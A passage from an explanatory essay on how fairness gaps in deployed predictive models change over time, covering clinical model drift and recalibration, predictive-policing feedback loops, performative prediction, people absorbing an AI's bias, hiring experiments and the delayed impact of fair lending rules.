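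For later years, Davis and colleagues describe the trends in the gaps in the text and show their sizes in charts. In the frozen models, the accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes. Women had started ahead, so men presumably fell further behind, mostly through false alarms. In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both Black and white patients but faster for Black patients, who must have lost their 1.3-point lead before a gap opened against them.

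The readmission model deteriorated most overall, but its race gaps stayed stable because its results for Black and white patients worsened together. Race gaps in calibration (how closely predicted risks match actual rates) were also generally stable in all three models, except that they rose in 2023 in the pneumonia and readmission models.

Whether fairness appeared to improve depended on the metric. In the frozen pneumonia model, calibration got worse for men and held steady for women, so the calibration gap between them narrowed, but the accuracy gap widened. A hospital that tracked only the calibration gap would have recorded an improvement in fairness, even though predictions had not improved for either group.

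*Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* provides further but more limited evidence of small gaps in later data, from a test on a later cohort of 77,481. The probability that the model ranks an admitted patient above one who was not admitted was 0.818 for women and 0.815 for men, and 0.809 for people aged 65 or over and 0.815 for younger people. A single later test can't show whether the gaps changed in the meantime or will change afterwards.

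### What updating does to a gap

The usual response to drift is to update the model. The updates in the surgical study were recalibrations, which adjust the predicted probabilities to fit recent cases without training a new model. Over ten years, the mortality model was recalibrated twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times. Recalibration changed overall performance more than it changed the gaps between groups, and its effect on those gaps varied.

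| Gap | In the frozen model | Effect of updating |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned it to near its 2013 size |
| Mortality accuracy, women and men | Widened | Slowed the widening |
| Pneumonia accuracy, women and men | Widened | No detectable effect |
| Pneumonia accuracy, Black and white patients | Widened | Improved both groups but left the gap |
| Pneumonia calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Undid the narrowing |

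The updates targeted only calibration across all patients, and 91% of the cases involved men, so a correction that fits the average patient will mostly fit men. Suppose a model understates men's risk by 2 points and gets women's risk right. The average error is about 1.8 points, so the update adds 1.8 points to everyone's predicted risk. Men's predictions are now nearly right, and women's are 1.8 points too high. If the model had understated risk by 2 points for both sexes, the update would have corrected both. If it had understated men's risk by 2 points and women's by 4, the update would have added about 2.2 points and reduced the difference in the size of their errors from 2 points to about 1.6.

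So whether such an update restores fairness depends largely on whether the smaller group's errors resemble the larger group's. In the real pneumonia model, the update improved calibration for both sexes, but more for men. Davis and colleagues think the number of men is the likely reason, although they did not test this. They also call the study exploratory and did not correct for the many comparisons, so any single row in the table deserves less confidence than the general finding that the effects varied.

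Training a new model on newer data is a bigger step than recalibration. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this, using records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks would bring repeated episodes of severe high blood sugar. The researchers divided each of four datasets into six periods and compared keeping the first model with retraining on only the latest period, on all the data so far, or on a random sample of all the data so far.

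They conclude that retraining on only the latest period consistently widened the gaps between groups, but their own averages are more mixed. The gap in true positive rates between boys and girls was 21 points without retraining, 16 with retraining on all past data and 13 with retraining on only the latest period. Between younger and older children, the gaps were 16, 12 and 17 points, which fits the conclusion. The results better support the finding that retraining on all past data gave smaller gaps than never retraining. This held for sex, age, caregivers' education and family income, and for both equal opportunity and demographic parity.

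Almuzaini, Pennock and colleagues (2022), in *ABCinML*, propose updates designed to improve fairness, unlike those in the comparisons above. Their method forecasts the mix of groups and outcomes in the next period and weights the training data to match, to correct bias before it affects anyone. They report promising results on several real datasets. The method depends on the mix being predictable, which is plausible for a steady rise in the share of women among college applicants but much less so for changes caused by a pandemic.

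In samples as small as the diabetes study's, chance also inflates gaps that researchers record as absolute values. Even if two groups have the same true positive rate, a sample will nearly always show some difference, which counts as a gap whichever group it favours. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) calculate how this affects comparisons between a frozen model and an updated one. In one of their examples, the frozen model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points. With 500 relevant cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, an audit would on average report an increase of only about 3 points, because chance gives the frozen model a measured gap of about 2. Averaging over ten such periods would narrow the uncertainty around that estimate without correcting the error.

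Whether updating a model narrows or widens the gap between groups can depend on how the analyst weights the records. Ceross and Zhu compared frozen and regularly updated models on US census data from 29 states. With every record weighted equally, updating narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points. When they applied the census weights, which reflect how many people each record represents, to the same predictions, updating widened the gap by 0.53 points. Updating raised the false positive rate for Black people under either weighting, so they did not benefit from the narrower gap in the first calculation.

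### Causes and harms

Several things changed in the veterans' hospitals at once. Women went from 7.6% of cases in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023, the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, and all three outcomes were unusual in 2020, early in the pandemic. The growing share of women can't by itself explain a frozen model's gap between men and women, since each rate is calculated for one sex. Changes in the rates of complications among men and among women can't be the whole explanation either. By Asiaee and Aryan's theorem, if only those had changed, the frozen models' false positive rates would have stayed the same for each sex, but they drifted for both sexes in all three models. Patients with the same outcome must therefore have come to look different in the data. They may have been sicker, surgeons may have chosen different patients, or hospitals may have changed how they recorded illness, and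 the performance figures aren't enough to tell which.

Records from live systems are often even harder to interpret. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use a commercial search platform to draw up shortlists for employers. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's chances of being shortlisted narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, with no documented retraining or deliberate intervention. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%. Halving both groups' chances would have reduced the gap only to a little over 3 points, so greater competition for places probably explains some but not all of the narrowing. The rest could come from changes in the candidates, the staff's habits or the platform, whose matching rules the vendor keeps secret. Galdón-Clavell concludes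 that the data are not enough to determine whether the process became fairer.

A model can also fail in use without anything having changed over time. Amsterdam trained a model called Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients, to pick out new applications for closer review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. It then ran a pilot on live applications and found that the system was still unfair. The population may have shifted, but the people officials had chosen to investigate may also have differed from ordinary applicants all along.

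A widening accuracy gap doesn't show which group would be harmed more, whatever caused the gap. Davis and colleagues measured how well the models predicted, and no surgeon acted on those predictions. If hospitals had used them, a false alarm might have led to closer monitoring, which could help the patient, or to a cancelled operation, which could harm them.

Bias causes harm much more directly in Cook County, because the assessment is used to calculate the tax bill. Liu estimates that the Chicago reform lowered the assessment of a $200,000 home by about 19% relative to one worth about $543,000. At Chicago's 2022 tax rate, that would save the owner of the cheaper home about $660 a year if the whole adjustment came from lowering that home's assessment. If the county instead raised the assessments of expensive homes, the owner of the cheaper one saved less.

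## Bias that a system's own decisions create

Testing a system only once also assumes that deploying it does not change the population. This assumption fails if a bank's refusals push people into more expensive debt. Lending decisions can also distort the bank's data without changing anyone's finances, because the bank only learns whether the people it approved repay. If it retrains its model on those records, the model can change even though the applicants have not. Both are examples of a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs or training data. The clearest analysis of how decisions distort data comes from research on policing.

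### Patrols and the records they produce

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. In PredPol, a widely used American program, each recorded crime raises the predicted risk in the same area for a while, somewhat as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes incidents that residents report, for example by calling 911, from incidents that officers discover on patrol. The software directly affects which incidents officers can discover, because it influences where they patrol.

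Their simplest model has one officer, two districts and no reports from residents. An urn holds a red ball for each incident on record in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day goes as follows:

1. Someone draws a ball at random. If it is red, the officer patrols A, and if it is black, B.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
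3. If the officer finds a crime, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Otherwise it goes back alone.

The aim is for a district with 60% of the crime to get 60% of the patrols. But police send patrols where they have recorded crime, and those patrols then add to the crime records for the same places.

Probability theorists call this a Pólya urn. Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first discovery happens to be in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next patrol goes to A with a probability of two thirds, and another discovery there becomes more likely. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on luck and on the urn's initial contents. With *a* red and *b* black balls at the start, the long-run share of red is a random draw from the distribution Beta(*a*, *b*).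 With one ball of each colour, every share between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one of the districts will end up with more than three quarters of the patrols.

A longer history reduces the role of luck but preserves any imbalance in the old records. Suppose the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls because police used to patrol A more heavily. A's long-run share of patrols will average 60% and will fall between 55% and 65% about two times in three. The officer's discoveries can't correct the imbalance, since a district with fewer visits produces fewer records even when it has as much crime.

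If the crime rates differ at all, the outcome is more extreme. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get about 52% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run it gets all of them. This is because B's records grow slightly faster, like savings at a slightly higher interest rate. However, getting close to that limit may take a very long time. At these rates, the number of records from A grows roughly as the number from B to the power of 10/11, so B's records would have to multiply about 2,000 times to halve the ratio of A's records to B's, which is unrealistic for a police department. The process is much faster when the crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old records, which gives new discoveries more weight.

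Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for Oakland, California. The district with the most recorded incidents had 609, the next had 379, and a third district, chosen at random, had 7. Estimates of actual drug use were much closer, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. They paired the first district with each of the other two in turn, counted only incidents that officers discovered, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. In both pairings, the simulation eventually sent all patrols to the first district. Based on estimated drug use, its correct share was 57% when paired with the second district and 61% when paired with the third.

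Reports from residents reduce the error considerably. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the first district's long-run share under the paper's formula is about 60% in the first pairing and 66% in the second. The calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate regardless of where police are sent, and Ensign and colleagues suspect that this assumption makes the result look too good.

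### Correcting the records

The proposed correction discards some of the officers' discoveries. After each discovery, it draws a second ball from the urn and adds a ball for the discovery only if the second ball is the other colour. If police spend 90% of their days in A, this discards 90% of the discoveries from A and 10% of those from B.

Suppose the crime rate is 20% in both districts. Over 100 days, the officer would find about 18 crimes in A and 2 in B, and the correction would keep an average of 1.8 from each. More generally, if p is the share of patrols that go to A, and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates:

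new records from A per day = p × λ_A × (1 − p)

new records from B per day = (1 − p) × λ_B × p

Both lines contain p × (1 − p), so the new records are in the ratio λ_A to λ_B however unevenly the police patrol. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. The correction only filters the data going in, so it needs no access to the software's code. In 300 simulated years of PredPol's own algorithm, patrols fluctuated around the correct split with the correction and wildly without it.

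The correction relies on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop people more readily in A, each visit there yields more records for the same amount of crime, and the corrected urn will settle on the wrong split. Ensign and colleagues concede that their solution might not work without this assumption. Their model also keeps crime rates fixed, so patrols never deter anyone. Because it describes districts rather than groups of people, an unequal split of patrols becomes a disparity between racial groups only if the groups live in different places or police treat them differently.

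### Five kinds of loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and classifies loops by the part of the process that a decision changes. It links each loop to one of three biases. Representation bias means the data include too little about some groups. Historical bias means the data are accurate but reflect earlier injustice. Measurement bias means the data are a worse proxy for the intended quantity in some groups than in others.

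| Loop | What a decision changes | Example | Bias it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | A voice assistant misunderstands non-native speakers, who stop using it, so it collects even less of their speech | Representation |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions | Historical |
| Feature | The information about the person | A borrower repays a loan and gets a higher credit score | Measurement |
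| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer sees only how well the people it hired perform | Representation |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high risk score leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely | Measurement |

The policing urn and the training of language models on text that earlier models wrote are both model loops. A single bank could have all five loops. Its refusals might discourage people from applying, damage the finances of those it refuses, and keep their cases out of the training data. Its approvals change credit scores, and its interest rates affect who defaults. A fairness rule that led the bank to approve more people who then defaulted could lower the credit scores of the group the rule was meant to help.

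It can be hard to tell from the data which loop is operating. When a college publishes its admission rule, some students learn more, which is an individual loop. Others only practise for the entrance test, which is a feature loop. Test scores rise in either case, but only the first group is better prepared for college. Pagan and colleagues call such loops adversarial because people act strategically to get a better decision.

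Researchers compared two ways a system's decisions can create bias by simulating a platform that decides whether to recommend one video to each of 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling simulation, users left if they did not get the recommendation, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The groups began almost equal in size, but the one with less interest in the video shrank from 504 users to 89. In the outcome simulation, recommendations changed the chance that users would click. The model started without bias, but after retraining it overestimated one group's interest by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and underestimated the other's by about as much.

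In the feature simulation, by contrast, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2, and this error disappeared as it collected more accurate information from clicks. In the model simulation, the platform started with a useless model and learned only from users who got the recommendation. Its predictions improved quickly for the more interested group and much more slowly for the other, so an audit's result would have depended heavily on when it was done. Because the simulations used invented rules, they establish that loops can remove bias as well as create it, but not how often either happens.

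### Loops that widen a gap and loops that narrow it

Engineers call a loop that amplifies changes "positive feedback" and one that dampens them "negative feedback". Pagan and colleagues point out that other fields often use "negative" to mean harmful, so the same loop can get opposite labels. The terms "amplifying" and "dampening" are clearer.

In the simplest case, each round of decisions multiplies the gap between groups by a fixed number m. Suppose the gap starts at 10 percentage points. If m is 1.2, it grows to 12 and then 14.4 points. If m is 0.5, it shrinks to 5 and then 2.5. If m is 1, it stays at 10. Similarly, when crime rates are equal, the loop on average preserves an imbalance in the urn.

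A dampening loop can also overcorrect. If m is −1.5, a 10-point gap in favour of group A becomes a 15-point gap in favour of group B, then a 22.5-point gap in favour of group A. An amplifying loop may level off, if only because no approval rate can exceed 100%. For such reasons, Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system reaches a stable state and whether that state is acceptable.

The multiplier also affects how long a one-time repair lasts. Suppose engineers reduce a 10-point gap to 2 points but leave m at 1.2. After nine rounds, the gap is back above 10 points. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, warn of this in online recommendation, where users whose tastes the model predicts poorly get less relevant suggestions, engage less and so supply less data to improve it. If m were 0.5 instead, a 10-point gap would fall to 1.25 points in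 three rounds without any repair. A snapshot evaluation can therefore overstate later bias as well as understate it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general mathematical account of models that affect what they predict. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results from deploying the model with those parameters. In performative prediction this distribution depends on θ, whereas in ordinary machine learning it is the same whichever model is in use.

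A test before release measures the gap in the original population, B(f_θ, P₀). Once the model is in use, people experience the gap B(f_θ, D(θ)).

Perdomo and colleagues represent retraining as choosing, at each step, the model that does best on the data the previous model produced:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) for Z drawn from D(θ_t)

Here Z is a person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. A model is **performatively stable** if retraining would return the same model:

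θ_PS = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) for Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

In words, no other model would predict better on the data that this one generates.

A stable model can still have created part of the gap it predicts. A loan version of the paper's biased-coin example shows how. Without the bank's influence, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would repay. But the bank offers better terms to people it expects to repay, so each percentage point by which its prediction exceeds 50% raises the true repayment rate by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by 0.2. The bank predicts 70% and 30%, and the true rates become 74% and 26%. It retrains and predicts 74% and 26%, and the rates move to 74.8% and 25.2%. With further retraining, they settle at 75% and 25%.

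At that point the bank's predictions are exactly right, and retraining changes nothing. But those predictions have made the difference in repayment 50 points instead of 40. Anyone who compared predicted risks with actual rates would find no fault with the model.

Stability is also different from **performative optimality**, which means having the lowest possible loss on the data that the model produces. If the loss is the squared error, the bank would do better to predict about 83% and 17%. These predictions would be exaggerated, since the actual rates would be about 77% and 23%. But repayment is easier to predict when the rates are closer to 0% or 100%, so the average squared error would drop slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183. A bank that cared only about its prediction error would therefore widen the difference in repayment to 53 points.

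Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and suitably curved, and if small changes to the model have small enough effects on the population. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. Newer results rely on much weaker assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn continually from new data will reach stability however the population responds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method for convex losses that works even if a tiny change in the model causes the population to change abruptly. The stable result may be a mixture that picks among several models at random. These theorems can help reduce the need for retraining, but they don't limit the gap between groups.

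The original framework also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution, regardless of what happened before. This is a strong assumption for lending, because someone the bank refused last year may still be paying off an expensive loan from another lender. The urn model also violates this assumption, because the same patrol rule can lead to very different records depending on where the first few discoveries happen.

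### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), who had tested predictive policing software in the field, responded to the theory of runaway policing in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* The paper uses data from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and were encouraged to patrol them when they had time. Either an algorithm or a police analyst chose the boxes. The trial assigned the two kinds of map to days at random, and officers did not know that there were two kinds. The comparison covers 249 days with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's.

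If the algorithm had directed police disproportionately towards minorities, their share of arrests should have been higher on the days when officers used its map. Across the three divisions, arrests of Black, Latino and white people divided up as follows (after an adjustment for the smaller number of algorithm days in one division):

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
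| Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| White | 13.8% | 13.4% |

The differences are tiny and not statistically significant (p = 0.70). Total arrests did not change significantly either.

Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled on days when patrols used the algorithm's map, from 33 to 61 in Foothill, 34 to 57 in North Hollywood and 102 to 208 in Southwest. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same under both maps in two divisions and lower under the algorithm's map in Foothill (8.5%, compared with 14.9%). But if patrols uncovered some of those crimes, dividing arrests by reported crimes would hide part of the patrols' effect on arrests.

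The racial mix of arrests in the boxes did not change by a statistically significant amount, but there were few arrests to compare. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of these arrests under the analyst's map and 76% under the algorithm's. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the data are also compatible with a real rise of ten percentage points or more.

The trial is good evidence against the claim that replacing an analyst with this algorithm immediately skews arrests across a police division. It is much weaker evidence against the urn model, for two reasons. First, the algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report, and did not learn from arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion over. Second, the trial chose between the two maps at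 random each day. A feedback loop develops as records accumulate over months, and both maps presumably drew on the same growing records. Any distortion that built up would have affected algorithm days and analyst days alike, so comparing them would not reveal it.

The trial also can't show that arrests were fair to begin with, because it uses the analyst's map only as a comparison. It didn't count stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The published version discloses that two of its three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, are co-founders and directors of PredPol, which is a reason to want independent evidence.

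### A later natural experiment

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studies an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose its daytime boxes, the areas it flagged for patrol. PredPol kept calculating boxes by the old method, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers saw before the change with similar boxes that they did not see afterwards.

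Showing a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, from an average of 9.3. Crime did not appear to move to neighbouring areas. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, which is more than their average of 0.5. Traffic incidents rose by about 0.8 from an average of 1.7, although this result is only marginally significant.

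Whether the loop dampens or amplifies the original choice of location therefore depends on which crimes the software learns from. When patrols deter burglary, the records show fewer burglaries, so the predicted risk falls and the patrols move elsewhere. When patrols lead to more records, as with traffic offences, using those records would amplify the original choice. This jurisdiction did not use traffic incidents to choose boxes, but it did use calls about gunshots.

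Jabri also found that the police presence reduced arrests of white people for serious violent crime in the boxes and the areas around them, without a proportional fall in arrests of Black people (p = 0.02 for the difference). The evidence was weaker in the boxes alone (p = 0.09). Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise.

These findings do not directly contradict the Los Angeles trial, because the two studies made different comparisons. Brantingham and colleagues compared two maps that both sent officers to particular places, while Jabri compared places on the officers' map with similar places that were not on it. Sending police to a place could increase racial disparities there whether a person or an algorithm chose it. Jabri had no records of where officers actually went, and the study measures only how a box on the map immediately affected crime and arrests. It did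 not track how those effects changed later predictions, so it supports individual steps in the loop but did not observe the full loop.

### People who learn from a biased model

A model can also change the people who use it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants called 53% of all the sets sad. A neural network trained on these answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

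A different group of 50 people first judged the sets of faces alone and called 49.9% of them sad. Then, in each of 300 rounds, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could change their own. Over those rounds, the share of sets they called sad before seeing the network's answer rose from 51% to 61%. They had learned the network's bias and applied it to new faces, rather than just copying its answers.

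No such change occurred when people saw other people's answers instead of the network's. Both the content of the answers and their label mattered. Participants' final figure was 55% when they saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and about 55% when they saw human answers labelled as AI.

The network exaggerated the original bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it called every set sad, because always guessing the more common answer is the best strategy when the faces don't help predict the label. Cleaner data can therefore prevent a network from amplifying the bias in its training data.

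Accurate systems had the opposite effect. In a separate task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With an algorithm that overestimated rightward movement, their bias towards the right rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had influenced them about equally.

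"Bias" in these tasks means a systematic error rather than unfairness to people. Another experiment tested something closer to social bias. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants who saw these pictures became more likely to choose a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

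The experiments tracked bias from people to a model and then to a second group of people, but did not include training a new network on the second group's answers. Whether the bias would keep growing after another round depends on how consistent those answers were, and perhaps on whether people see other evidence in between. The participants saw hundreds of faces in quick succession and never learned the correct answers, which may have made it unusually easy to pick up a bias.

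### Who stays in the applicant pool

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports two field experiments in hiring that test an early step in the sampling loop, in which a system changes who applies. Using AI to assess applicants for technology jobs reduced the gap between men and women in completing an application, so the applicant pool changed in favour of women, the underrepresented group. Survey answers suggest that women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators. Showing the AI's scores to human evaluators also closed a gap in their assessments that had disadvantaged women.

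Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States and found effects both against and in favour of women. Requiring applicants to record interview answers with no interviewer present reduced the share who continued by 45 percentage points compared with requiring no interview, while a live online interview reduced it by 17 points. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. But when an AI tool and professional recruiters scored the same completed interviews, the AI gave women higher scores than the recruiters did, and the share of women on its shortlists was over 10 points higher.

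The interview format put people off, apparently because they thought it less fair and expected more competition, so the result does not mean that AI scoring itself deterred women. Neither experiment tracked how hiring decisions affected later applicants, which would be necessary to show a full loop. But the later experiment illustrates a problem with testing the scoring tool only on completed interviews. The test would include the women whom the tool scored more favourably than recruiters did, but leave out those who had already dropped out.

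## Whether decisions fair at each step are fair over time

The fourth premise behind a single test is that decisions that are fair at each moment are also fair over time. Under this premise, a bank that finds equal true positive rates between groups every year should count as fair for the whole period. The premise may fail because equal yearly rates can add up to unequal totals, and because a decision that is fair when it is made can leave the groups with unequal prospects later.

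### Equal every year, unequal in total

In this example, the bank accepts the following numbers of qualified applicants, meaning people who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 80 of 100 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Year two | 50 of 100 (50%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| Both years | 130 of 200 (65%) | 106 of 200 (53%) |

The bank satisfies equal opportunity in each year, but there is a gap of 12 percentage points over the two years combined. The gap arises because the bank was stricter in year two, when 90% of group B's qualified applicants applied but only half of group A's did. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data can disappear in the combined data.

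D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues found the paradox in 2020 when they simulated a lender over many rounds. Borrowers who repaid got a higher credit score, borrowers who defaulted got a lower one, and both could apply again. The lender enforced equal opportunity at every step, yet the groups' true positive rates differed over the whole simulation. In *ML-fairness-gym*, a Google Research post about the simulation software, Srinivasan (2020) concludes that the equal opportunity metric is difficult to interpret when the population is changing.

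The total may not be the better measure. If a recession forced the bank to become stricter, each qualified person in group B still had the same chance as a qualified person in group A who applied in the same year, so it is hard to say what the bank did wrong. But if the bank became stricter because more people from group B were applying, the total would show a problem that the yearly checks missed.

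Equal totals can also hide yearly disparities. Suppose the bank accepts 90 of 100 qualified applicants from group A in year one and 40 of 100 in year two. From group B, it accepts 126 of 180 in year one and 4 of 20 in year two. Group B's acceptance rate is 20 percentage points lower in both years, but the two-year total for each group is 130 of 200. An auditor who wants to rule out both problems has to check the yearly rates and the totals.

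### What a loan does to a credit score

Simpson's paradox can occur even if the bank's decisions don't affect anyone. When they do affect people, equal treatment can also change how well off each group is. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studied whether common fairness rules benefit a disadvantaged group.

Their model covers one round of lending. Everyone has a credit score x, and ρ(x) is the chance that a person with that score would repay. Borrowers who repay gain points, borrowers who default lose points, and a refusal leaves the score as it was. For a group g, let π_g(x) be the share of its members who have score x, and τ_g(x) the share of those members whom the bank approves. Δ(x) is the average change in score among borrowers who start at x. The change in the group's mean score is then:

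Δμ_g = the sum over all scores x of π_g(x) × τ_g(x) × Δ(x)

Liu and colleagues call a positive value "improvement", zero "stagnation" and a negative value "active harm". A group suffers "relative harm" if it does worse than it would have under a bank that only maximised profit.

In their experiments, repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting costs 150, so:

Δ(x) = 75 × ρ(x) − 150 × (1 − ρ(x)) = 225 × ρ(x) − 150

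Borrowers therefore gain on average only if their chance of repaying is above 2/3. If the bank earns 1 on a good loan and loses 4 on a bad one, its average profit is 5 × ρ(x) − 4, so it lends only to people whose chance is above 0.8. Loans to people between 2/3 and 0.8 would help the average borrower but cost the bank money, and loans to people below 2/3 would hurt both on average.

Suppose group B has 100 members, as follows.

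| Chance of repaying | Members of group B | Average score change per loan | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 30 | −37.5 | −1.5 |
| 30% | 40 | −82.5 | −2.5 |

The outcome curve plots the change in a group's mean score against the share of the group that the bank approves, starting with the safest applicants. For group B it rises to a peak and then falls:

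| Share of group B approved | Change in group B's mean score |
|---|---|
| 10% | +5.25 |
| 30% | +6.75 |
| 48% | 0 |
| 60% | −4.5 |

A bank that maximises profit approves only the safest 10% of group B. Suppose that group A has 900 members, of whom 60% have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest a 50% chance. The bank would approve 60% of group A, so demographic parity requires it to change at least one group's rate. Cutting group A's rate would lose many profitable loans, so the most profitable way to comply is to approve 60% of group B too. That lowers group B's threshold from a 90% chance of repaying to 50%, well below 2/3, and the group's mean score falls by 4.5 points. Demographic parity, which was supposed to help group B, therefore causes it active harm. Equal opportunity would do almost as much damage here, because the bank would approve about 57% of group B and the group's mean score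 would fall by about 3.4 points.

The result depends heavily on the relative size of the groups. If group A had 200 members instead of 900, its profits would not outweigh so many losses in group B. The bank would then satisfy demographic parity by approving 30% of each group, which is the best rate for group B.

Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each cause improvement, stagnation or decline. In some populations demographic parity does harm while equal opportunity helps, and in others the reverse is true. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if a profit-maximising bank would approve fewer people from that group overall but a larger share of those who would repay. The bank may then equalise the true positive rates partly by lowering that group's rate. In the model, profit maximisation never causes active harm as long as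 every loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score.

### The credit data and the assumptions

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers. When a bad loan cost the bank four times what a good one earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation raised it by similar amounts. When a bad loan cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously to both groups, and neither fairness rule lowered the Black group's average score.

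The scores and repayment rates are real, but the changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, so the study did not observe any group's scores falling under a fairness rule. The model also requires an accurate estimate of how each loan affects its borrower. It tracks only a group's mean score, so a group can be classed as stagnating even when half its members gain and half lose. A credit score is also a narrow measure of welfare, since a loan might pay for training that leads to a better job.

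The assumption that refusals do no harm is particularly important. Liu and colleagues defend it by noting that a refused application lowers a credit score only slightly compared with a default. But if refusals push people into more expensive debt, the damage could be much larger. Suppose each refusal lowers the applicant's score by 50 points. Profit maximisation would refuse 90 members of group B, and the group's mean score would fall by about 40 points. Demographic parity would refuse only 40, and the mean would fall by 24.5. In this example, parity is better for group B whenever a refusal lowers a score by more than about 20 points. Which policy is better for the group therefore depends on how much harm a refusal does, which most fairness tests do not measure.

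Measurement error can also strengthen the case for fairness rules. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends to fewer people in that group than it profitably could, so a rule that increases lending to them is more likely to help them.

Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the approval rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's mean score, subject to a limit on lost profit. For group B in the example, this would mean approving 30%, which would cost the bank 10 out of a total profit of 275. Demographic parity costs the bank 55 and leaves group B worse off. However, the bank can find the 30% rate only by estimating how loans affect people, and an error in that estimate could lead it to approve too many or too few.

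### Repeating the decision

The model stops after one round because, as Liu and colleagues point out, changes in the economy might outweigh the effects of lending over longer periods. Simulations with more rounds have produced conflicting results:

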